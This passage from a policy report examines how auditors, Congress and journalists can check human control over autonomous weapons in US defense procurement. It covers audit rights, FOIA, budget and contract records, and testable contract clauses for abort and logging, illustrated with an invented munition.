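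The order doesn't define "federal contractor", and an other transaction agreement is not an ordinary procurement contract, so the manufacturer of this munition could argue that the order doesn't cover the company. A small firm with one customer may not want to test that argument. The order also doesn't define a congressional request, which leaves room for dispute over whether a request from GAO, an arm of Congress, counts.

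Defense contractor employees have more legal protection than their employers when they disclose problems to Congress. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that section 4701 of title 10 still protects these employees when they tell members of Congress about legal violations or substantial dangers to public safety. Tillipman has said that this law doesn't protect the company from losing its contract. An engineer who tells Congress that the abort command fails therefore has a statutory defence against being fired, but a company that sends a committee the test report showing the failure may have no such defence against losing its contract.

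### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency nominally has 20 working days to decide. Real waits are often far longer. Three exemptions do most of the damage to a request about a weapon:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which probably includes most of the invented munition's engagement log.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, the government no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.
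- Exemption 5 covers advice and drafts that precede a decision.

A signed approval of the search mode is a final decision, so FOIA exemption 5 shouldn't cover it. A journalist would rather have a staff memo arguing that the search mode wasn't ready, but exemption 5 could well cover that. If the Army classified the approval, exemption 1 may block release of both documents.

For other transaction agreements, section 4021 of title 10 also lets the Defense Department withhold proposals and technical information for five years if companies submitted them in confidence. The Freedom of Information Act covers only agency records, so requesters usually can't use it to obtain telemetry that exists only on the manufacturer's servers.

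Narrow requests for routine documents are more likely to succeed. An agency may be able to release the date and title of an exemption note, or the number of waivers in a year, even when the contents are exempt. It must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Agencies can't use these exemptions to withhold records from Congress, but they usually treat a member who isn't acting for a committee like any other requester.

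### Why audit clauses mostly reach costs

Contracts give the government audit rights mainly to stop companies from overcharging it. The standard clause for negotiated contracts lets auditors examine records of the costs a company claims and the pricing data it certified. An auditor could therefore learn that a company billed 900 hours for work on an abort control without being entitled to check whether the control works.

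There is one useful hook. If the contract requires performance reports, the standard clause also lets the government examine the data behind them. A programme office that wants to check behaviour later can require a report on, say, every failed abort command. The government can also inspect and test what it buys under separate clauses, which may reveal more than an audit. (Officials have been rewriting the federal acquisition regulation since 2025, so check the clause numbers and wording against the contract itself.)

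Under ordinary negotiated contracts, GAO may examine records that "directly pertain to" the contract and involve transactions relating to it. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court let GAO see records of the direct costs of fixed-price drug contracts, but not the company's records of research, marketing and other indirect costs. By that logic, a company that developed its targeting software with its own money and sold the Army a finished product could try to withhold its development files from GAO.

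Commercial purchases give the government even fewer rights to records. Because the market price is supposed to protect the buyer, the seller usually doesn't have to certify its costs, and most of the procedures for auditing them don't apply. Above a dollar threshold, GAO can normally still examine directly pertinent records, but the company doesn't have to create records that it wouldn't otherwise keep. If the ranking software never stored how long an operator looked at the truck, GAO can't use this right to get that figure.

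Policy is moving further in this direction. The White House's April 2026 order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, favours fixed prices for defined outcomes, which give auditors less reason to ask what the work cost. The House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would limit the clauses that apply to commercial products, according to Field.

### When GAO can open an other transaction agreement

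The invented munition falls under yet another set of rules. *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022) requires an access clause in prototype agreements that provide for total payments above $5 million. The clause lets the Comptroller General examine "the records of any party to the agreement" and of anyone else who takes part in the work. Because the wording isn't limited to costs, this right is broader on paper than GAO's right under an ordinary contract.

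The exceptions remove much of this access. The requirement doesn't apply to a company that, in the preceding year, made no other agreement giving the government audit access. If a company's only government agreements that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO can see only the types of record that those agreements made available.

Suppose the munition agreement is worth $40 million. The airframe maker had an ordinary Navy contract the year before, with an audit clause, so GAO can examine its records. The guidance software came from a second firm whose only earlier deal was a small prototype agreement that gave access to its invoices, so GAO can examine only those. The start-up that wrote the ranking software, which put the truck at the top of the list, had never worked for the government, so GAO has no right to its records.

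This is not rare, because a common way to qualify for a prototype agreement is to include a nontraditional defense contractor, and these companies are the most likely to fall under the exceptions. The policy reason is reasonable, since a small software firm may turn down a deal that brings federal auditors into its office. The department can still choose to ask for more access in the agreement, and the statute does not forbid it.

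The head of the contracting activity can also waive the clause in the public interest, but must notify Congress and the Comptroller General and explain why before signing. An auditor who finds no clause in the $40 million agreement should ask for either that notice or evidence that an exception applied. GAO's right to examine the companies' records expires three years after the final payment. If the Army makes that payment in March 2027, the right ends in March 2030, even if the munition is still in service. GAO can still ask the Army for the Army's copies after that.

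If the Army held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, the Army can move to production without holding another. The department can award the production deal under the prototype authority, under ordinary procurement law or under procedures that the secretary sets. The auditor has to find out which route the department used, because access rights may depend on it. Field lists a proposal to require public reporting of other transactions on the same terms as other contracts, which might eventually give outsiders a little more information.

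### Whether anyone is left to read them

DOT&E has a statutory right to the department's records and data, including classified and proprietary material, when the director needs them for the job, but it has been losing the staff who would use that right. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The reason he gave in his memo was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

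The fiscal 2027 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. Whether the Pentagon defends this cut on the same grounds is unconfirmed. The argument about duplication has some merit, since the services run their own tests, but they also want the weapons they test. The Senate committee's text would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work against adaptive adversaries.

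Congress hasn't settled the office's funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill of November 15, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), did not yet have a number. Stopgap funding ran only to December 11, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Another stopgap would probably keep the office near its earlier funding level.

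In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals broke the law, which requires giving Congress notice and reasons, but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. The office kept its legal powers, but Storch's successor had good reason to wonder about the consequences of an unwelcome report. Also in September, Hegseth announced an overhaul of inspector general complaints, saying that people had turned the process into a weapon and that anonymous complaints would end. An operator who wants to report a broken abort control anonymously would need to check which channels still allow it.

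Even a well-funded office needs people who have a clearance and can read software. An accountant can confirm that the log shows four seconds between the truck's appearance and the operator's click, but it takes an engineer to find out whether the clock started when the software ranked the truck or when the screen displayed it. People with both qualifications can usually earn more building these systems than auditing them. The number working for GAO, the inspector general or DOT&E is unconfirmed. They also lack a common standard, since the department's framework for assessing AI models isn't due until June 2027.

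### After a finding

If GAO or the inspector general finds that the Army broke a human control requirement, they can recommend changes but can't order them. The department has 180 days to tell Congress what it is doing about a GAO recommendation, and it may disagree with the recommendation. Corrective action for the invented munition might mean disabling the search mode, retraining operators or holding the review that the programme office skipped.

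Congress has more leverage because it controls the money. It can forbid spending on the search mode or withhold part of a programme's funds until it receives a document. Officials who spend the money anyway may violate the Antideficiency Act. The Act requires violations to be reported to Congress and carries criminal penalties, though prosecutors almost never seek them.

Travel limits work in a similar way. Field reports that the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA restricts travel funds in several places, in one case until the secretary reports progress on the department's preferred route for buying software. Such a limit inconveniences senior officials without taking weapons away from troops. It is a better penalty for a missing waiver notice than for buying the wrong truck, because the official can end it by sending the notice. The limits may not survive in the final text, which negotiators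 expected to release in early December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The Army has contract remedies only if the company broke a term. If the company delivered an abort control that doesn't work, the Army may be able to reject the munitions, withhold payment, demand a repair or end the agreement, depending on the contract. If the company delivered exactly what the Army ordered and a commander used it over a town in violation of the approval's conditions, the Army has no contract remedy against the company.

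Private parties have almost no way to sue over the violation itself. Directive 3000.09 gives them no right to sue, and a citizen who only objects to the weapon hasn't suffered the personal injury that federal courts require. The truck driver's family would have an injury, but courts have refused to review decisions to strike targets abroad, as the federal appeals court in Washington did in *Jaber v. United States* (2017), a case about a drone strike in Yemen. The law that lets people claim damages from the government excludes combatant activities in wartime and claims that arise in foreign countries. American soldiers injured in service generally can't claim damages under it either.

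Lawsuits can succeed only on narrow issues. A requester can sue for records, and a whistleblower can sue over retaliation. Someone who knows that a company lied to get paid may have a claim under the False Claims Act. A losing bidder might challenge an award, though mainly over how the Army chose the winner.

For the invented munition, the table below is based on three assumptions: the Army classified the weapon's approval, performance and combat records, GAO's access clause applies in full, and no official uses a blocking power. "With clearance" means the record is obtainable with clearance.

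| Record | GAO | Inspector general | Defense committees | DOT&E | Contracting officer | Journalist or researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified budget papers | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable |
| Agreement and statement of work | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable, with deletions |
| Unclassified waiver notice | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable | Obtainable, perhaps slowly |
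| Senior approval | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | Not obtainable |
| Government test reports | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | Not obtainable |
| Company cost records | Obtainable | Obtainable by subpoena | Obtainable by subpoena | Not obtainable | Obtainable if the agreement allows | Not obtainable |
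| Source code and company test data | With clearance | With clearance, by subpoena | With clearance, by subpoena | Not obtainable unless delivered to the department | With clearance, if the agreement allows | Not obtainable |
| Mission orders and engagement log | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance | With clearance, if needed for its duties | Not obtainable | Not obtainable |

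## Finding the systems in budget and contract records

Checking a human control requirement starts with a list of the systems it covers, because even an auditor with every clearance has to ask for records by name. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of its autonomous weapons, so outsiders have to build one from budget papers, contract data and AI inventories. These sources serve other purposes, and none has a field for whether a weapon can choose its own target.

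### Budget lines

Many new weapons first appear in the Pentagon's research budget, which is divided into programme elements, each with a code, a title and an amount. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists them for fiscal 2027, and a companion document, the P-1, does the same for procurement. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025, so it helps to search for both names.

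A program element code shows which organization holds the money and what stage the work has reached, but not whether the work involves autonomy. In 0604539D8Z, the code for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, "06" stands for research and development, "04" for the prototype stage, and "D8Z" for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Army codes end in A and Special Operations Command codes in BB.

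Justification books explain the budget lines. For a research line, a form called the R-2 describes the purpose and the planned work, the R-3 breaks down the costs and may name contractors, and the R-4 gives a schedule. Readers can search these forms for phrases such as "automatic target recognition" or "collaborative autonomy" (drones that coordinate with each other). The forms seldom describe what an operator must do. The Department of War also publishes a book of costs by weapon, but it covers major programmes, according to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, so a $40 million munition is unlikely to be in it.

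Budget line titles are a poor guide to which lines fund AI. Three Army research lines with "Artificial Intelligence" in their names had a total of $68 million in fiscal 2026, and the Army requested nothing for any of them in fiscal 2027. The work may have moved to lines with vaguer names, in which case a keyword search could wrongly suggest that the Army had lost interest in AI. One possible destination is "Technology Maturation Initiatives", for which the Army requested $315 million. If the Army had paid for the invented munition from a line like that, nobody could find the munition from the title.

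Amounts can be a better clue than names. A line called "Unmanned System Common Development" went from $9 million in fiscal 2025 to just over $1 billion in fiscal 2026, then down to a request for $37 million. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, also has a budget of $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The R-1 doesn't show that this is the same money, but a jump of that size is a good reason to check the justification book.

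### Following the money for one group

The group that Senator Ernst asked about is a useful test because its budget line is public and enormous. Her $55 billion is a rounded version of a single line in the R-1:

| Source of money | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appropriations | None | $1.0 billion |
| Reconciliation | $225.9 million | $53.6 billion |
| Total | $225.9 million | $54.6 billion |

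Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Budget papers call money from these bills "mandatory" and money from the yearly appropriations acts "discretionary". News stories about the group's growth mostly compare the two totals, but the fiscal 2026 money must also have come from reconciliation, because the subtotals in the R-1 add up only if it came from the 2025 reconciliation law. The $1 billion would then be the first discretionary money under this code.

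Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of comptroller, gave reporters three reasons for putting so much of the request into reconciliation: the department gets more flexibility over when to commit the money, some of the increases are one-time, and the technology is changing quickly (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026)). This choice leaves 98 percent of the request dependent on a bill that Congress may never pass.

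Senior Republicans were sceptical from the start. In June, Mitch McConnell, chair of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, called another reconciliation bill with defense money "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). In late October the bill's passage was still in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). It is unconfirmed whether Congress has acted since, and from January 3 a Democratic majority would have to pass the bill. Citing the $55 billion as spending may overstate the group's budget more than fiftyfold.

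If the bill fails, the money may become harder to trace. Smith reported that Emil Michael, the research chief, said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap autonomous ones. Drone money could then come from budget lines that Congress approved for other purposes. An auditor would have to read the department's reprogramming requests, in which it asks Congress for permission to move money between lines. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in September that the department might also request some weapons through a separate spending bill for the war with Iran.

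The next step is to get from the money to the weapons. The official slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) divide $53.6 billion, the same amount as the group's reconciliation request, into five broad areas. ExecutiveGov gives the amounts:

- $16.9 billion to procure unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems
- $13.5 billion for contested logistics, meaning supply under attack
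- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

None of these is a weapon. The slides list two aircraft, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-25 refuelling drone, under a separate $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems.

The largest item is also in an unusual part of the budget, because the whole request is research money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the department can buy items with research money but typically doesn't "buy a large lot" of one thing, Breaking Defense reported. Yet $16.9 billion would buy many drones, and an auditor who looks for purchased weapons only in the procurement books would miss all of them.

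The group is also hard to search for by name. ExecutiveGov assigns the $53.6 billion to the Drone Dominance programme, while the R-1 assigns it to the group. Senator Roger Wicker said at a hearing that Drone Dominance concentrates on the smallest drones and that the group would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, according to the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset (*USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls the group the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", so a search for the official name would miss that article.

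Someone who knows a program's name may still look in the wrong budget book. DroneXL (2026) reported that Pentagon leaders moved Replicator, the drone initiative that became the group, to Special Operations Command in late 2025. But the D8Z in the code means the money is in the defense secretary's part of the budget, so someone who read only the command's part wouldn't find it.

Many of the weapons will probably be listed under other organisations. Hurst said that "a lot of the programs themselves will be executed with the services", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The public information divides the $54.6 billion line into five categories, and a senator's remark identifies two types of machine. It is unconfirmed whether the group's full justification forms name any weapons.

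Hegseth's June 29 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), put the group and its funding lines under a new manager for unmanned systems. Within 90 days of appointment, the manager must list every existing programme in the portfolio, with its cost, schedule and resources. The list may be finished by now, but this is unconfirmed. A committee looking for autonomous weapons should probably ask for it first, although it would be incomplete because the memo excludes bigger drones, the largest acquisition programmes and a Navy programme for medium uncrewed ships. The manager can also classify information about the portfolio, so journalists may never see the list.

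### Contract data, solicitations and subcontracts

Budget papers mostly describe plans, so an auditor needs contract data to find out what the department bought. The public can search federal awards on SAM.gov and USAspending.gov. Pentagon awards appear after a 90-day delay, and classified contracts generally don't appear.

Awards are difficult to connect to budget lines. For many awards, USAspending shows which Treasury account paid. For the autonomous warfare group, that would be the Pentagon-wide research account, which also pays for missile defense, cyber operations and hundreds of other things. The data don't include the programme element, so an auditor has to infer the budget line from the funding office, date, company and description.

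A solicitation is often more revealing than the award because the buyer has to tell companies what the weapon should do. Suppose the Army's solicitation for the invented munition described a weapon that can "find and strike vehicles after loss of the radio link". An operator with no link can't pick a vehicle that the munition finds later, so the munition would have to pick it, even though the word "autonomous" doesn't appear. The finished weapon may still lack this function, since companies often negotiate requirements away.

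Not all solicitations are on SAM.gov. Some go only to members of a consortium, a group of companies that compete for prototype work through a common manager. The June memo also makes the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms, the main point of contact with industry for the new portfolio. An auditor should therefore check the unit's own postings.

Other transaction agreements need a separate search because USAspending has generally left them out. The proposal in the fiscal 2027 NDAA to report them like other contracts would help fix this. For now, Pentagon award numbers can help identify them. In most, the character after the two-digit year gives the type of instrument, and a 9 usually means an other transaction. The Pentagon also announces most awards of $7.5 million or more on its website, sometimes with a clearer description than the database has. If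 the Army bought through a consortium, though, the public record may name the consortium's manager instead of the firm that built the weapon.

Subcontract reports can identify the software supplier, which is often the most important company for autonomy. Prime contractors must report direct subcontracts above a fairly low dollar threshold, but not the subcontractors' own suppliers. The rule covers ordinary contracts and doesn't automatically apply to other transaction agreements. The start-up that wrote the invented munition's ranking software may therefore be missing from the public record unless it put out a press release.

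The table shows how much an auditor can learn about autonomy from each field.

| Field | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget title and description | The purpose, and sometimes a function such as target recognition | The modes of a particular weapon |
| Product or service code | That the department bought an unmanned aircraft, a missile, software or research | Whether the product selects targets |
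| Award description | Occasionally the name of the system | Usually everything else; "prototype project" is a typical entry |
| Company name | A supplier known for autonomy software | Which of its products the department bought |
| Award number | The type of agreement, and a key for finding later changes | What the changes did |
| Solicitation text | Functions the buyer wanted | What the company delivered |
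| Other transaction notice | The existence of a prototype, and perhaps its purpose | Often the firm doing the work |
| Subcontract report | A direct supplier of software or sensors | Lower tiers, and most suppliers under other transactions |
| AI inventory entry | That officials regard the project as AI | Secret projects, and autonomous weapons without AI |

A match in one field needs further checking. A product code for unmanned aircraft, for example, covers both drones that an operator flies by hand and drones that search for targets on their own. It is better to record why each system is on the list, such as "solicitation asks for target selection without a link", than just to mark it as autonomous.

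### The Pentagon's AI inventory

The department has tried to list its own AI projects, and a GAO review in February 2022 counted at least 685, ranging from unmanned systems to target recognition. The Army had about 232, of which 23 had become procurement programmes, and the Navy had 215, of which about 39 were funded through procurement (Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022)). According to the article, the data were incomplete.

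GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explained part of the problem a month later. It found that the inventory excluded classified activities and that the department had no overall plan for finishing it. Officials said later phases would deal with the limitations. GAO made seven recommendations about AI strategy, the inventory and cooperation between offices, and the department agreed with all of them.

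GAO now lists six of the seven recommendations as implemented, including the one to write a roadmap for preparing the inventory and the related budget data. The department produced the roadmap after a White House order of October 2023 led the budget office to ask for a plan to capture AI investments. GAO closed the recommendation because the roadmap exists, so the closure doesn't establish that the department followed it or that anyone has added the secret projects to the inventory. The current total is unconfirmed, and the figure of 685 is too old to use for it.

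In the recommendation that is still open, GAO asked for guidance on the roles of the services and other offices that work on AI. The department's chief AI office issued a charter in November 2024 but had not published the directive defining those roles by August 2025, when the department reorganised the office. If nobody has clearly told the Army which office must report the ranking software, the munition's programme office and the start-up's sponsor could each reasonably assume that the other had reported it.

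Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the White House budget office exempts the Defense Department from listing its individual uses.

An auditor starting from an AI inventory, even a complete one, would need to go through it entry by entry and then add the older weapons it omits. Most AI projects have nothing to do with weapons, and under Directive 3000.09 a weapon that follows simple programmed rules can be autonomous without anyone calling it AI.

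### Estimating how many systems are missing

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many systems are on neither. In an invented example, an auditor finds 60 systems with autonomous functions in budget papers and 45 in contract records, with 27 appearing in both. Together the lists contain 78 different systems (60 + 45 − 27).

The budget papers include 27 of the 45 systems in the contract records, or 60 percent. If they also include 60 percent of all the systems, then the total is

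60 × 45 / 27 = 100,

and about 22 systems are missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marks in the next.

With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95 percent range of very roughly 82 to 116. A bigger worry is that large programmes tend to be on both lists, because the method works only if being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If there were really 150 systems, two unrelated lists of these sizes would share about 18. Large programmes could push the overlap up to 27, and the auditor would then estimate 100 and miss a third of the total.

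Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the auditor fails to recognise seven of the 27 shared systems because their names differ between the lists, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 135. The autonomous warfare group's weapons could have a similar effect, since contracts may name them individually while the budget covers them all in one line.

Secret programmes always make the estimate too low. If 30 secret systems exist and neither list can contain them, they don't change the 60, the 45 or the 27, so the formula still gives 100 when the true total is 130. Searching the same public records more carefully wouldn't help, because these systems can't appear in them.

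The R-1 requests $58.7 billion for "Classified Programs" in fiscal 2027, more than a quarter of the ordinary research request, so a count from public records could miss a significant number of systems. That share doesn't show what fraction of autonomous weapons are secret, because the money may go to satellites, sensors or crewed aircraft. The auditor in this example should report 78 identified systems and an estimate of about 100 that could appear in public records, and say that the number of secret systems is unknown. A committee or GAO, with clearances, could count the secret systems and add them to the total.

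### Autonomy without a new purchase

All these searches look for purchases, so they can miss autonomy that the department adds without buying a weapon. The department can add it in either of the two software layers that CSIS describes, one on the drone and one above it that combines intelligence and assigns tasks to many drones.

Budget and contract records may not show when a military starts using a general-purpose AI model for targeting. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that all the military services were using Anthropic's products, The Cipher Brief reported. A contract database would list such purchases as software or a subscription, perhaps through a reseller. A headquarters could use a subscription to summarise supply reports and later to rank targets, without a new contract, budget line or solicitation. Slotkin also said that the services were supposed to stop using Anthropic's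 products within two months. Replacing one model with another could change which targets the software recommends without changing the contract for the weapon.

The budget is especially uninformative if the money comes from operation and maintenance accounts, which cover running costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 uses documents that include the R-1 and P-1 to define the most specific budget level for most weapons spending, but for operation and maintenance it defines that level as the whole account. A software subscription could therefore be a tiny part of a sum that also pays for fuel and repairs.

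Shared command software causes a related problem, because an auditor who lists only weapons would miss it. The Pentagon made Maven Smart System the backbone of its joint command network in March 2026, but every service still builds its own software, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Adding only Maven to the list would therefore leave out the services' versions.

Updates to older weapons are just as easy to overlook. Suppose the Army bought an earlier version of the invented munition in 2023 that had only the homing mode, which made it semi-autonomous. In 2026 the company sends an update that adds the search mode. The munition is now an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but the only public trace might be a $1.2 million change to the old contract, described as "software sustainment".

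To catch such changes, an auditor has to keep checking the contracts for weapons already on the list or previously ruled out. Budget lines for software are also worth reading. For instance, the R-1 has a $23 million request for "Weaponeering Code Sustainment". Weaponeering means working out which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage to a target. The title doesn't show whether the code uses AI or recommends anything to a commander.

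Listing software versions, not just weapons, also helps. An entry for the invented munition would give the version, the date the Army installed it and whether it includes the search mode. Public records will rarely supply all three, so the auditor should ask the programme office when an update last changed how the weapon finds or selects targets.

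## Reading the contract for human control

After finding the agreement for the invented munition, an auditor next checks whether it requires the company to build anything that keeps a person in control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't bind contractors, so the company only has to deliver what it promised in the agreement. If the Army left operator control out of it, the company could meet every term and still deliver a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

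### Where the requirement can get lost

A defense agreement is usually a bundle of documents, and a requirement can drop out between any two of them.

The statement of work lists the company's tasks. For the hypothetical munition, one task might be to "design and integrate an abort function". The company could finish that task and still produce an abort function that rarely works. The performance specification sets out what the finished weapon must do, so a requirement for a working abort function belongs there. By convention, "shall" in a specification creates a binding requirement and "should" expresses a preference. If the wording is that the operator "should be able to abort", the Army has little ground for rejecting a munition that does not abort on command.

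Prototype agreements can be looser. The Army may publish a one-page description of its problem and then adopt the winning company's proposal as the technical part of the agreement, so the company in effect writes the standard for its own work. An auditor should check whether the agreement incorporates the proposal and which document prevails if they conflict.

Data deliverables are the documents and files the company must hand over. Ordinary defense contracts put them in a contract data requirements list, with a format, due date and approving office for each. If the list leaves out the abort test data, the Army may never receive them, even if it paid for the tests. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a munition must meet before the Army takes it and pays.

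A quick check is to take every sentence in the specification that mentions the operator and look for a matching deliverable and acceptance test. If a requirement has neither, the company can fail to meet it without anyone in the Army finding out.

The requirement also has to be in the subcontracts. The start-up that wrote the invented munition's ranking software signed with the airframe maker, not with the Army. If the Army wants the software to record how long the truck was on the screen, the airframe maker has to write that requirement into the start-up's subcontract.

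### A clause the company can fail

Suppose the specification for the invented munition contains this sentence:

> The system shall support human judgment over the use of force.

The word "shall" makes the clause binding, but nobody can test whether the company has met it, since even a video screen or a training manual supports human judgment in some sense. The company can therefore claim that almost anything it delivers complies. The programme office can also claim to have carried the policy into the contract, because the clause resembles the directive.

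A testable clause for the homing mode might read like this:

> The munition shall not begin an attack until the operator has selected one vehicle on the screen and then pressed "confirm". The control station shall show the selected vehicle for at least 10 seconds before it accepts a confirmation. If the operator does not confirm within 40 seconds, or the radio link fails first, the munition shall cancel the selection and keep circling. For each selection, the control station shall log the operator's identity, the software version, the image on the screen, and the times of selection and of confirmation or cancellation.

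This clause specifies what the operator must do, how long they have, what the system does by default if no one answers, and what the log must record, so an engineer could write a test for every sentence in it.

The default, meaning what the software does if the operator does not respond, deserves the closest reading. If the software instead selected the vehicle and attacked after 40 seconds unless the operator objected, the screen could look much the same, but a distracted operator would permit an attack by doing nothing. Under the directive, the weapon would change from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised autonomous.

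The search mode needs a different clause because no operator picks the vehicle. The clause could confine the munition to the area and time limit the operator entered before launch, and require it to turn away within two seconds of an abort command and to stop searching if it loses the radio link. That last requirement would contradict the invented solicitation, which was for a munition that finds and strikes vehicles after losing the link. The Army would have to choose between the two, a choice it can avoid with the wording "shall support human judgment."

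Vague language can be reasonable in an early prototype agreement, because nobody yet knows whether operators need ten seconds or three to decide. A guess could leave them too little time to think, or so much that moving vehicles escape. It makes sense for the Army to set the number after trials with soldiers but before production. An auditor who finds a vague clause in the prototype agreement should therefore check the production agreement before concluding that the Army never wrote a more specific one.

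### Acceptance tests and later changes

Even a precise clause doesn't help much if the acceptance test is weak. Suppose the Army accepts the invented munition after three successful abort demonstrations. An abort control that fails half the time would pass with a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight. Thirty successes in thirty tries are better, but a control that works only 90 percent of the time would still pass about 4 percent of the time:

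0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

Thirty abort tests without a failure support a claim of about 90 percent reliability, with roughly 95 percent confidence. To claim 99 percent at the same confidence, the Army would need about 300 tests without a failure. It would probably run most of them with reusable drones or in simulation, and the auditor would have to ask how closely those resemble the real munition. The test conditions matter as much as the number of tests, since 300 successful aborts on a range without jamming are little evidence that an abort would work over a jammed radio link.

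Under ordinary contracts, acceptance is usually final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes. Under an other transaction agreement, the Army's remedies after acceptance depend on what the parties negotiated.

Change control determines who may alter the weapon afterwards. In the invented munition, the 10-second minimum might be a number in a settings file. If the agreement controls only the code, a technician could change that number to 1 without needing anyone's approval. The agreement should therefore treat settings and AI model files as part of the controlled version. It should also require the Army's written approval and a repeat of the relevant tests for any change to how the munition finds, selects or attacks targets.

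Auditors should also ask to see any deviations, which are written permissions to deliver something that does not meet the specification. A deviation that reads "image logging deferred to next release" would explain why the log of the truck strike has no picture.

### Rights to the files

A company can meet the logging requirement and still leave the Army unable to interpret the log. Suppose the invented control station writes "ACK=1" beside the truck's coordinates. The log format document would show whether that means the operator pressed "confirm", the operator failed to object, or the munition only received a message. The interface documents describe the messages that pass between the screen, the radio and the munition, including whether an abort command takes priority over a video upload. With the log format and interface documents, an independent laboratory could attach its own recorder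 and check the company's log against the recording.

Source code is necessary less often. An auditor might need it to confirm that the company removed the search mode instead of hiding it, or that no timer can set ACK to 1. If the ranking software uses a large AI model, an auditor learns less from the code because the behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, so the right to run the exact version in a laboratory is more useful. Companies have good reason to resist handing over code, which may be most of what a small firm owns. Inspecting it at the company's premises is a sensible compromise if the agreement allows it.

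The Pentagon's standard terms for noncommercial products link the government's rights mainly to who paid for development:

- If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights.
- If both sides paid, it normally gets government purpose rights. It can use the material and share it with others for government work, but not for commercial purposes. These rights normally become unlimited after five years.
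- If the company paid for everything, the government gets narrower rights that mostly keep the material inside the government.

For commercial software, the government usually gets the company's ordinary licence. However, it gets unlimited rights in data needed to operate and maintain a product, regardless of who paid. This helps auditors because a programme office could argue that such data includes the log format. None of these terms automatically applies to an other transaction agreement, so the auditor has to read the agreement itself.

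The government can also hold unlimited rights in a document it has never received, because those rights govern what it may do with a file, not whether the contractor has to deliver it. If a programme office negotiates generous rights but leaves the log format off the list of deliverables, it may have to buy the format years later from a company that knows it has no competitor.

### What the fiscal 2027 bills would change

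Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would make government purpose rights the default. Field reports that section 861 of the House bill applies them to all technical data, software and software documentation under "a contract, subcontract, or other agreement" unless someone proves otherwise. The company would then probably have to show that the Army hadn't paid for the invented munition's interface documents, rather than the Army having to show that it had. "Other agreement" might cover other transactions, depending on the bill's definitions, which are unconfirmed.

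Section 804 of the Senate bill is narrower because it covers only noncommercial products and services and doesn't address how the rights pass to commercial suppliers or subcontractors. If the start-up sells its ranking software as a commercial product, the Army could gain rights to the airframe maker's interface documents and still get only a standard licence for the program that ranked the truck first.

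Section 803 of the House bill would limit clauses for commercial products. This could make auditors' work harder, because a programme office might have to negotiate documentation terms that a standard clause would otherwise have included. Among the smaller changes, section 862 would create an ombudsman whom both sides could consult voluntarily about intellectual property disputes, and section 1637 would stop companies from using government data to train commercial models. Both bills would widen the department's authority to reverse-engineer products, which might help when a supplier has gone out of business and left no documents.

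These provisions may not become law. Defense Daily reported that Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that major "right to repair" reforms would make it into the final act, and the changes to data rights are closely related to those reforms. Even if the provisions pass, programme offices would still need to list the files they want.

### What the fiscal 2026 act already requires

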